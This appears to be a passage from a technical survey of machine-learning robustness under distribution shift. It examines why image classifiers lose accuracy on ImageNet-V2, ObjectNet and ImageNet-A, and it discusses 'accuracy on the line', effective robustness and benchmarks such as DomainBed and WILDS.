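The last bracket is the generalization gap, which here is only the sampling error from drawing 10,000 pictures from D′. Nobody had tuned a network on these pictures, so ordinary sampling theory applies. It gives a margin of at most about one percentage point at 95% confidence and two at 99.99%, which is far too small to explain the drop.

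The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which researchers' repeated use of S has inflated scores on it. Nobody can measure this gap for a single network, because nobody can compute A(D). But Recht and colleagues reasoned that it should grow over time, since later networks followed more rounds of tuning on the same pictures. If so, some of the later gains on the original set would be missing on the new one, and the line would have a slope below 1. The slope was 1.11, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 1.19. This is good evidence against growing overfitting, but as Recht and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't rule out overfitting that inflates every network's original score by about the same number of points.

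That leaves the middle bracket, the distribution gap. The team also had direct evidence for it from two other versions of the new set, which they had built from the same pool of candidates. One used pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and the other used the ten most often selected pictures in each category.

| Version | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
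| Matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Most often selected | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three versions contain Flickr pictures that passed the same check for wrong labels, yet the average score varies by 14 points between versions. The best and worst of the more modern convolutional networks in the study differed by about as much. Someone who tested networks on only the most often selected pictures would have concluded that they do slightly better on new data.

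Networks scored 12 points lower on the matched test set than on the original. This drop was hard to explain because the original set's average selection frequency was 0.71, slightly lower than the matched set's, which suggested that the matched set was slightly easier.

### Matching on a noisy measurement

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching had let in harder pictures. They illustrate this with a pile A of rigged coins that always land heads and a pile B of fair coins. To find coins in pile B that match pile A, someone flips every coin ten times and keeps those from B that land heads every time, as about one fair coin in a thousand will. These coins have the same record as those in pile A, but only new flips can reveal the difference, because the fair coins will then land heads only about half the time.

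The workers' judgements correspond to the flips. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of a picture's true selection frequency, which is how often people in general would select it. The Flickr pool contains many pictures with low true frequencies because nobody has filtered it. A count of eight out of ten is therefore more likely to overestimate the true frequency of a Flickr picture than that of an ImageNet picture. The average of 0.73 came from the same judgements that the team had used to choose the pictures, so it could not reveal the overestimate.

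Engstrom and colleagues also give a formula for a simplified case. Suppose the true frequencies in the raw pool follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Suppose those of the original ImageNet pictures, the target, follow Beta(α+1, β), which leans towards higher values. If k out of n workers select a candidate, the collectors accept it with a probability proportional to the ratio of how common that count is among ImageNet pictures to how common it is in the pool. Here, that ratio is proportional to k + α.

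A picture with true frequency s gets ns selections on average, so its chance of acceptance is proportional to ns + α. The term ns favours high frequencies in exactly the way needed to turn the pool into the target. The term α is the same for every picture, so it lets in an unfiltered sample of the pool. Scaling the two parts to add up to 1 gives

new set = n/(n+α+β) × target + (α+β)/(n+α+β) × raw pool.

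With ten workers and α = β = 2, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14, so about 71% of the new set follows the target distribution and 29% follows the raw pool. The average true frequency is 0.60 in the target and 0.50 in the pool, which makes it about 0.57 in the new set. The observed frequencies still match the target and average 0.60. Forty workers would reduce the pool's share to 9%, but no finite number of workers would remove it. These values of α and β are illustrative, but Engstrom and colleagues fitted more flexible curves to the real data.

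They then showed each picture from both sets to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for V2, so V2, which had appeared to lead by two points, was now more than four points behind. Both figures are higher than in the first experiment, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and admitted only workers with good records. To make sure these changes did not explain the result, they also reanalysed the first team's data. When they matched pictures using five workers' judgements and checked them against the remaining judgements, the first five overstated the true average by two to three points. Matching with five workers instead of ten also increased the networks' drop from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noise was the cause.

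Finally, they estimated how accurate the networks would be if V2 had the same true selection frequencies as the original set. Reweighting V2 by the 40 workers' judgements reduced the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, but this leaves some of the same bias because 40 judgements are noisy too. Correcting for the noise with a statistical model reduced the drop to 3.6 ± 1.5 points, while the jackknife, a more general correction, reduced it to 4.6. By the model's estimate, about 70% of the original drop came from selection.

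Even the remaining 3.6 points are not necessarily fragility, because two effects that the model leaves out would make V2 harder. Some workers select pictures more freely than others, which adds noise. The original pictures have also passed two groups of judges, ImageNet's and the later ones, whose standards may have differed slightly, while the V2 pictures have passed only the later group.

The correction also weakens the argument against overfitting, because the slope fell from 1.13 ± 0.05 in Engstrom and colleagues' fit to 1.01 ± 0.09. Later networks still show no sign of having gained less on new pictures than on old ones, but a slope slightly below 1 is now within the margin of error.

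The networks may still do badly on the harder pictures. Recht and colleagues had themselves blamed the drop on slightly harder pictures, and Engstrom and colleagues explain how those pictures got into the new test set. So it no longer seems that networks lose 12 points on pictures that people find just as easy.

### How people did on the same pictures

If V2 is simply harder, people should do worse on it too. Recht and colleagues had sketched a model that makes this precise. Each test-taker has a skill s, and the difficulty of the pictures follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. Average accuracy is then

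Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Making the pictures harder raises μ and lowers every test-taker's accuracy, but keeps their ranking the same. The model fits the networks' results well, although Recht and colleagues offered it only as an illustration. It also implies that two test-takers with equal scores on the old pictures will have equal scores on the new ones. This should hold for a person and a network if both find the same pictures hard.

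Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) made the comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Five people first trained on other ImageNet pictures, since few people can tell apart ImageNet's 118 breeds of dog. They then labelled 1,000 pictures from the original test set and 1,000 from V2, shuffled together. They could consult a written guide and 100 example pictures per category, and they spent a median of 26 seconds on each picture. An answer counted as correct if it matched any valid label for the picture.

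| | Original | ImageNet-V2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |

The best network, FixRes, had nearly the same score as person D on the original pictures, but the two were five points apart on V2. This could not happen if people and networks shared a single scale of difficulty. The V2 pictures must be harder for networks in some way that hardly affects trained people.

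The networks and the people also made different errors. All 72 networks in the study misclassified the same 27 pictures, mostly of objects. All five people misclassified the same ten pictures, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. Only two pictures were on both lists. However, the networks were more accurate on pictures that people labelled quickly, so there is some overlap between what networks and people find difficult.

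This may be consistent with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that people select V2 pictures less often, because the two tasks differ. A Mechanical Turk worker looks over a grid and decides whether each picture fits a given label. Shankar's labellers had training and as much time as they wanted, so a less obvious picture might have taken them more effort without causing an error. Their data show a small sign of this, since the labellers' median time was a minute or less for 756 of the original pictures but only 714 of the V2 pictures. V2 is probably a little harder for people, but not hard enough to lower a careful person's score by much.

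The human sample is limited because it has only five labellers, all of whom co-wrote the paper. Three had annotated the test pictures earlier, although they took a six-month break before training. The other two, D and E, had never seen the pictures, and their scores also fell by less than a point. Each labeller's score has a margin of error of one to two points, so a small human drop is possible, but a drop as large as the networks' is very unlikely.

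Recht and colleagues had found something similar on a smaller scale with CIFAR-10. They built a new test set of 2,000 tiny pictures, and common networks lost about eight points. They gave nine graduate students the pictures from each set that were hardest for networks, and the students scored on average 0.8 points higher on the new ones. The team also trained networks to tell old test pictures from new ones, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. Networks can therefore score lower on a new test set even when people do just as well on it and a network trained on a few thousand examples can barely tell it from the old one.

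### Pictures with more than one right answer

ImageNet gives each picture one official label, and ordinary accuracy counts every other answer as wrong. Shankar and colleagues show a picture labelled "desk" that also contains a screen, a monitor and a coffee mug, all of which are ImageNet categories. Another is labelled "picket fence", but the fence is behind a groom and a woman in a gown. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that for nearly a third of ImageNet pictures with several objects, the official label does not name the object people consider the main one. If such pictures are more common in a new test set, accuracy will fall even if networks recognise everything in them.

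When Shankar and colleagues accepted any valid label, the networks' drop was between five and eight points instead of 11 to 14. Labelling probably accounts for much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it. The team had annotated pictures from all three versions of V2, and it is unclear which version the test pictures came from. If some came from the easier versions, that would also make the drop smaller. This uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison with people, because they labelled the same pictures as the networks.

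Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, went further and attributed most of the drop to labelling. Across the 315 networks they tested, the drop ranged from 6 to 14 points with the official labels. When they accepted any valid label, it ranged from 0 to 11 points, and 78 networks lost less than one point. In their data, about 48% of V2 pictures had more than one valid label, compared with 16% of the original pictures.

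But the labels for the two sets came from different projects with different procedures. Those for V2 came from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024). If the V2 annotators were more willing to accept an extra label, more answers would count as correct on V2, and the drop would shrink even if the pictures were no different. There is reason to suspect this. Anzaku and colleagues cite estimates by Shankar and colleagues, based on one team's annotations of both sets, that 30.0% of original pictures and 34.4% of V2 pictures have several valid labels, a difference of about four points instead of 32.

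Anzaku and colleagues' own results don't support their conclusion that networks on average do equally well or better on V2. They compared pictures with the same number of valid labels and checked whether a network's top guesses included all of those labels. In most of these comparisons, the typical network did worse on V2. Labelling clearly explains part of the drop, but a good estimate of how much would require using the same procedure for both sets.

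### Objects in odd places

Recht and colleagues tried to keep everything the same, whereas Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, deliberately changed what ImageNet pictures have in common. Photographs posted online tend to show chairs upright, from the front, and in rooms where one would expect them. A network can use all of these as shortcuts.

Barbu and colleagues paid 5,982 people to photograph objects in their own homes. An app randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 ways to turn the object. It then drew a box on the phone's screen to show how to position the object. The team kept 50,000 of the 95,824 pictures, covering 313 categories. Checkers rejected a picture only if it clearly broke the instructions, so that the set would not favour pictures that people find easy. The licence forbids training on the pictures.

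On the 113 categories that ObjectNet and ImageNet share, six well-known networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet. Barbu and colleagues attribute this to ObjectNet's random rooms, angles and positions. But its pictures also differ from ImageNet's in ways that were not randomised, including how much else is in view.

*Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021) tested how much this clutter mattered. Borji cropped all 18,574 pictures from the shared categories to a box around the labelled object and ran the networks on the cropped pictures. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for whole pictures. When Borji ran the networks on both whole and cropped pictures, the gain was 20 to 30 points, though the scores for whole pictures were lower than in the original paper. For bananas, accuracy rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. Much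 of the reported drop therefore came from difficulty finding the right object in a busy scene, which is a real weakness, but a different one from failing to recognise a chair on its side.

Subtracting 10 to 15 points from the original drop still leaves a large one, of roughly 25 to 35 points. Borji estimates that at least 15 points would remain even if cropping added 30 points to the original results, but that 30-point gain is an assumed best case, not a measurement. The comparison also favors the networks, because cropping locates the object for them in ObjectNet pictures, while the ImageNet scores come from uncropped pictures.

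Borji also found some wrong labels, and many objects that people can identify only after careful inspection. But poor pictures are unlikely to explain most of the remaining drop. According to Borji, Barbu and colleagues reported human accuracy of around 95%, although those people were naming objects they saw in a scene, which is not quite the same task. ObjectNet is therefore much stronger evidence of fragility than ImageNet-V2, but it supports a narrower claim than the headline figure of 40 to 45 points suggests.

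### Pictures that one network got wrong

ImageNet-A contains only pictures that one particular ResNet-50 misclassified. That ResNet-50 would score zero on the set however good the network was, so its score doesn't measure how fragile it is.

The filter also distorts the scores of other networks. ResNet-50 is wrong about roughly a quarter of ordinary ImageNet pictures. Suppose a test set keeps only those pictures, and weaker networks fail on all of them while stronger networks fail on only some. Every network up to ResNet-50 then scores zero. Beyond it, each extra point of ordinary accuracy comes from the quarter that the filter kept, so it adds about four points on the filtered set. A plot of filtered against ordinary accuracy is therefore flat up to ResNet-50 and then rises steeply. Real networks' errors overlap less neatly, but the plot for ImageNet-A does bend at ResNet-50. The bend is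 there because ResNet-50 was the filter, and a different filter would move it, so it doesn't show a sudden gain in robustness among networks slightly better than ResNet-50.

Networks that are equally accurate on the ordinary test set can also get very different scores on the filtered set. ResNet-50 scores zero because the set contains only pictures it got wrong. A network that is just as accurate overall but shares only three quarters of those errors will score 25%. Even a second ResNet-50, trained from different random starting values, should score above zero, since some of the first one's errors were accidents of a single training run. Filtering by one network's errors treats those accidents as lasting properties of the pictures.

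A filtered set is still useful for finding pictures that networks get wrong, and a low score is more informative when the network is unrelated to the one used for filtering. But the drop from ImageNet to ImageNet-A depends on the filter, so it is not an estimate of how much accuracy a network would lose in a new place.

### Telling the explanations apart

Two accuracy scores are not enough to separate these explanations. To check whether labeling explains the gap, the same people need to annotate both test sets and record every valid answer, ideally in one shuffled batch so that they don't know which set a picture came from. Teams with different standards can create or hide an accuracy gap of several points.

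Collectors should use one group of workers to choose the pictures and another to measure how recognisable the chosen pictures are. If Recht and colleagues had kept half of their workers' judgements out of the selection, they could have seen that the matched pictures were less recognisable than the other half suggested. For future data sets, they recommend the simpler safeguard of keeping a random part of the original collection hidden for several years. That part would come from the same distribution as the public test set, so any drop in accuracy beyond chance would point to overfitting. If networks helped to choose the pictures, as with ImageNet-A, the ranking should leave out those networks and closely related ones.

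Telling whether a new test set is harder requires a comparison with people. If people and networks with similar scores on the old set lose about the same amount of accuracy on the new one, the new set is probably just harder. If only the networks lose accuracy, as on V2, something about the new pictures affects networks but not people. This is the best evidence of fragility that a new test set can provide, but it doesn't identify the feature responsible.

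Nobody can yet subtract all of these effects from the V2 drop. Engstrom and colleagues corrected for selection but kept the official labels, while Shankar and colleagues corrected the labels but not the selection. The two corrections probably overlap, because workers may be less likely to select a picture for "desk" if a large screen hides most of the desk. Adding the corrections would count some pictures twice. A combined estimate would require testing both people and networks on the same pictures, with the true selection frequency and every valid label known for each picture.

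## Does ordinary test accuracy already predict accuracy under shift?

Whatever caused the drop on ImageNet-V2, the networks kept nearly the same ranking, and a straight line predicted each network's new score from its original one. If this held for every shift, a developer could choose the network with the highest in-distribution accuracy, and shift tests would add little to the choice.

### Thousands of models on a line

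Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how widely the pattern holds. In each experiment they trained many models on one distribution, scored them on held-out data from that distribution and on shifted data, and plotted one score against the other. They trained more than 3,000 models, some with older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an input based on similar training examples.

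A straight line through raw accuracies cannot hold everywhere, because accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%. The ImageNet-V2 line, for example, would give a network with 10% on the original set a score of −9% on the new one. Miller and colleagues therefore rescaled both accuracies with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal curve Φ. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. On this scale, going from 90% to 95% is almost three times as large a step as going from 50% to 55%. The logit, log(p/(1 − p)), has a similar effect. Accuracy on the line is the pattern

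Φ⁻¹(acc_shifted) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(acc_in) + b, with a > 0,

where a and b are the same for all the models. The table shows how well such lines fitted. R² is the share of the variation in shifted scores that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
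| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Camera traps, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| Camera traps, networks trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10.2, longer training, more data and different settings moved models along the line but not off it. Even models trained on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set lay on the same line. This wide range of model quality helps explain the high R² values. When some models are very poor and others very good, a line can account for most of the variation and still be a poor predictor of which of two good models will do better under shift.

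Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to test tumour detection, showed no linear trend between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

Miller and colleagues also used the line to investigate why networks do worse on new versions of CIFAR-10. They tested networks that had been trained on ImageNet, which includes the CIFAR-10 categories, but not on CIFAR-10 itself. These networks lay on a different line, closer to equal scores on the old and new pictures, but they still scored lower on the new ones. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on the original collection, and part from the new pictures being harder for networks.

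### Why a line can appear

Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simple case. Two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common. An input x is a list of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum θ·x and answers with its sign. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), so

Φ⁻¹(acc_in) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

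The shift replaces μ with αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and σ with γσ. Substituting these gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_shifted) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_in) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ. The last term is therefore close to zero, and all the classifiers lie near one line with slope α/γ. If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% in-distribution accuracy has about 87.5% accuracy after the shift, and one with 80% accuracy drops to about 72%.

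This argument holds only if Δ is unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. A shift that reverses a shortcut violates that condition, because training has given the shortcut weight in θ. The last term is then negative, and it is largest in magnitude for the classifiers that rely most on the shortcut. These may also have the highest in-distribution accuracy.

The argument also depends on the noise keeping its shape. On CIFAR-10 pictures with ordinary random noise, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues used noise with the same correlations between pixels as the pictures.

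### Robustness beyond the line

Where networks' ordinary and shifted accuracies fall along a line, anything that raises a network's ordinary accuracy will usually raise its shifted accuracy too. To separate this effect from robustness, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare a model that scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% under shift with one that scores 90% and 76%. The second model does slightly better under shift, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with five for the first.

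Their measure, effective robustness, is

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_in(f)),

where β is the shifted accuracy that a line fitted to ordinary models predicts. Suppose the ImageNet-V2 line is the baseline. It predicts 68.6% for a model with 80% and 79.7% for a model with 90%, so the first model's effective robustness is +6.4 points and the second's is −3.7. Someone who had to use one of the two on the shifted data should still choose the second, because it makes fewer errors there.

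A model's effective robustness can rise while its accuracy falls on both test sets. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a model's answers with random guesses moves it above the line. For example, if a network scores 80% on ImageNet and 68.6% on V2, replacing 30% of its answers with guesses among the 1,000 categories lowers its scores to about 56% and 48%. The line predicts 42% on V2 for a network that scores 56% on ImageNet, so its effective robustness has risen from zero to six points.

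Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness, τ(f′) = acc_shifted(f′) − acc_shifted(f), where f is the model before a change meant to make it robust and f′ is the model after. In the guessing example, τ is about −21 points. They found a milder version of this in real networks, using tests that score each network on its worst frame among neighbouring video frames. On one such test, networks trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but among ResNet-50 models the average relative robustness was −8.5 points. Most methods designed to improve robustness gave no effective robustness on the natural shifts in the study. The main exceptions were some networks trained on much more data.

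The same adjustment matters when researchers compare two shifted test sets. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies it to language models by removing the part of each shifted score that in-distribution performance predicts, then checks whether the remainders are correlated. Without this step, scores on two shifted tests could be correlated simply because stronger models do better on both.

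### Hospitals, cameras and styles

If ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift, training methods designed for new environments should rarely beat plain training. Researchers have tested this mainly on two collections of data sets, DomainBed and WILDS.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven image data sets, each split into domains. PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. VLCS combines four photograph collections, and Terra Incognita uses four of the camera-trap locations from Beery and colleagues' study. Researchers usually train a network on all but one domain and test it on the remaining one, such as the sketches in PACS. WILDS has splits closer to practical use. In Camelyon17, the test images come from a hospital not used in training, and in the WILDS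 camera-trap set they come from new cameras. In the satellite set they come from later years, and networks are scored by their accuracy in the region where they do worst.

Plain training, or empirical risk minimisation, pools the training domains and minimises the average error, ignoring which domain an example came from. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms under the same conditions in their DomainBed benchmark and found that carefully implemented plain training matched the best published results. On digits rotated by different angles, plain training averaged 98.0% and an earlier specialised method 97.2%. The comparison was not entirely like for like, because plain training benefited from modern networks and altered training images, but this supports their point that some of the earlier gains came from differences in experimental conditions. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal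 Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes this as DomainBed's main lesson, and adds that large gaps between ordinary and shifted performance remain on WILDS.

One such condition is how researchers choose a method's settings. A developer preparing for an unseen hospital has no data from it to tune on, so a researcher who tunes on the test hospital gets a score that the developer could not reproduce. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that pretraining on ImageNet can also leak information about the test domain, most clearly when that domain resembles ImageNet.

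How well ordinary test accuracy predicts accuracy under shift also depends on the kind of shift. *OoD Bench* (2022) points out that the domains in PACS and VLCS differ mainly in the kinds of pictures they contain. Sketches, for example, lack the colours and textures of photographs, but a feature that indicated "dog" in training does not therefore indicate "horse" in the test.

In Colored MNIST, a set of artificially coloured digits, colour predicts the label in the same direction in two domains (with strengths of +90% and +80%) and in the opposite direction in a third (−90%). *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports that all the baseline methods had high accuracy in the first two domains and poor accuracy in the third. Adding a +70% domain left a large gap between the worst domain and the typical one, but adding a −80% domain made the gap much smaller, presumably because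 the training data then included examples with the reversed relation.

### Exceptions to the line

Networks with the same in-distribution accuracy can behave very differently after a shift. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ in ways that the held-out data do not test. They found that such models diverged on stress tests, which probe behaviour outside the training distribution. The Camelyon17 results look similar, since knowing that a model has 95% held-out accuracy is almost no help in predicting its accuracy at the new hospital.

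Models with higher in-distribution accuracy can also do worse under shift. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this on several real data sets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. By contrast, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) found in *Assaying Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* that the two accuracies tend to rise together. Some of their patterns were flat or unclear, but they did not observe a trade-off. Teney and colleagues suggest that other studies may have missed inverse patterns because researchers often use in-distribution accuracy to decide which models to keep. If the most robust models have lower in-distribution accuracy, this discards them before anyone tests them under shift.

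Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that besides shortcuts, noisy training data can turn the correlation negative when the inputs also contain many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label. They prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's error under shift in these conditions.

These results show that ordinary test accuracy does not always predict accuracy under shift, but they don't contradict the pattern that Miller and colleagues measured. Miller and colleagues had published exceptions themselves, and had limited their proposed rule to particular shifts and to models trained in the standard way on only the original data.

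### Shifts that reward a shortcut

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) explain both the line and the success of plain training by arguing that most popular benchmarks do not change shortcuts in a way that hurts the networks using them. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on a shortcut, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition, which is that the shortcut's relation to the label must reverse or weaken enough.

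The cow and camel example shows what "sufficiently" means. In training, the background matched the animal in 95% of pictures, so the background classifier scored 95%. The shape classifier scored 90%. A third classifier could use the background for a random half of the pictures and the shape for the other half.

| Background matches the animal in | Shape only | Half and half | Background only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
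| 95% of pictures (training) | 90% | 92.5% | 95% |
| 98% (new region) | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 92% (new region) | 90% | 91% | 92% |
| 50% (new region) | 90% | 70% | 50% |

In a region with a 98% match, the classifier that relies most on the background scores highest, and the three classifiers lie on a rising line. A developer who used this region as a robustness test would choose the worst of the three for a region with a 50% match. At a 92% match, the shortcut is weaker than in training, but relying on it still raises the score. The order reverses only when the match falls below 90%.

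The researcher Sanmi Koyejo gives a medical example in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). A network learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly from the chest tubes that doctors insert as treatment. If most X-rays of collapsed lungs at a second hospital also show a tube, relying on tubes will raise the network's accuracy there too. The network could still miss the condition in patients who have not yet been treated, who most need the diagnosis.

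Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked data sets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most showed accuracy on the line. They call these data sets misspecified for testing robustness to shortcuts and recommend choosing ones that don't show this pattern. They also suggest looking for real-world events that changed the data, such as a pandemic. A misspecified data set can still be a fair test of other things, such as whether a network stays accurate with a new scanner.

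But a line among real networks does not prove that a shift leaves shortcuts harmless, because the line depends on which networks the researchers include. Suppose every network uses the background for half of the pictures, and they differ only in their accuracy s at recognising shapes. Their in-distribution accuracy is 47.5% + s/2, and their accuracy in the region with a 50% match is 25% + s/2. They all lie exactly on a line, yet each loses 22.5 points because of the shortcut. A network that used only shape would score far above that line, so the test could detect such a network if someone built one. Evidence is therefore more convincing when it comes from a wide mix of networks than from many similar ones.

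### Images on which better networks do worse

A data set that shows the line overall may still contain images for which the relation is inverse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to find them. It works as follows:

1. Train a large number of networks on the original data (1,800 for chest X-rays) and measure their in-distribution accuracy.
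2. Run every network on every shifted image and record whether its answer is right.
3. Choose how many images, S, to select, and give each image j a weight s_j between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights step by step to minimise corr(acc_in, acc_selected) + λ(S − Σ s_j)². The first term lowers the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the selected images. The second keeps the total weight close to S.
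5. Measure the correlation again on networks that played no part in the selection. The researchers used 60% of the networks to learn the weights, 20% to choose among versions of the selection and 20% for the final result.

The X-ray networks were trained on four collections to detect whether an image showed any abnormality. The shifted set was a fifth collection, with 71,433 images from a single institution. The correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all these images but −0.60 over a selected 55,000. For Terra Incognita, the correlation was 0.89 over all 6,122 images from the new location but −0.77 over a selected 1,000.

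One may object that an optimiser set up to find a negative correlation will find one. This is easy with two networks. Suppose network A classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and network B 75, with 15 images that only A gets right and 10 that only B gets right. Removing 11 of the 15 that only A gets right leaves B ahead by 75 to 69, but this is not evidence about the robustness of either network.

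Testing on the networks held out in step 5 addresses part of this objection well. If the selection had only exploited chance features of particular training runs, the negative correlation should have vanished in new networks. Many of the new networks closely resembled those used for selection, so the researchers also repeated the test with entirely separate families of designs. This changed the strength of the correlation but not their conclusion.

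This result conflicts with the model of skill and difficulty that Recht and colleagues sketched. In that model, a more skilled network is more likely to be right about any given image, so no selection of images could produce a lasting negative correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift. Networks with lower in-distribution accuracy must therefore be more likely to be right about some images.

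The evidence is stronger for some data sets than for others. The next table compares the selected images with random selections of the same size and with the images that the most networks got wrong. The rank correlation uses only the order of the networks.

| Data set | Images selected | Correlation | Rank correlation | Correlation, random images | Correlation, most misclassified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
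| Chest X-rays | 40,000 (56%) | −0.97 | −0.98 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Terra Incognita | 1,000 (16%) | −0.77 | −0.22 | 0.89 | −0.24 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| PACS sketches | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

The result for 40,000 X-rays is very strong on both measures. The headline result for 55,000 is less secure, since the paper's full table gives −0.46 where its figure gives −0.60. The rank correlation is close to zero for Terra Incognita and positive for Camelyon17 and PACS. The two measures can disagree in this way when a few unusual networks dominate the ordinary correlation. *ODP-Bench* (2025) recommends rank correlation because it found cases where a few very weak models produced a good linear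 fit despite little agreement in rank. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues state that using rank correlation doesn't change their conclusions, which is true for the X-rays but not for every data set.

The random selections show that the number of images does not explain the result, but they do not test whether the optimiser could produce a large inverse subset from any data. The small PACS subset is more informative on this point, because an optimiser that could do so should have found a subset with more than 6% of the sketches.

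The test on the most-misclassified images is meant to rule out general difficulty and wrong labels as explanations. The researchers describe the correlation on these images as near zero, but for the X-rays it ranges from −0.44 to 0.85 depending on how many images they selected. For selections of up to 1,000 X-rays it is exactly zero, probably because every network misclassified all of them, so there were no differences to correlate.

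Wrong labels could therefore still explain some of the inverse pattern. In a yes-or-no task, a correct reading of a mislabelled X-ray counts as an error, so better networks will score worse on such images. The X-ray collections also followed different annotation guidelines, so a network that had learned the original rules well could score lower wherever the new rules differed.

Another result in the study counts against this explanation. Vision-language models that had not been trained specifically for the task showed a correlation of 0.94 on the selected X-rays. If the labels were the main problem, better models of this kind would probably do worse too. But the researchers acknowledge that these models may have seen the images before, so the comparison isn't decisive.

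Even a reliable inverse correlation shows only how consistently accuracy under shift falls as in-distribution accuracy rises, not by how much. It also describes the average over the selected images, so a minority of images on which the weaker networks do much better can outweigh many on which the better networks do slightly better. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, makes a stronger claim in MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, warning that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of new data. But a negative correlation does not require the top network to come last, and the 6% figure comes from the PACS subset, where the rank correlation is positive. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues are more careful in the conference abstract, where they write that accuracy on the line "can be" an artifact of combining different kinds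 of images, though another version has "is often".

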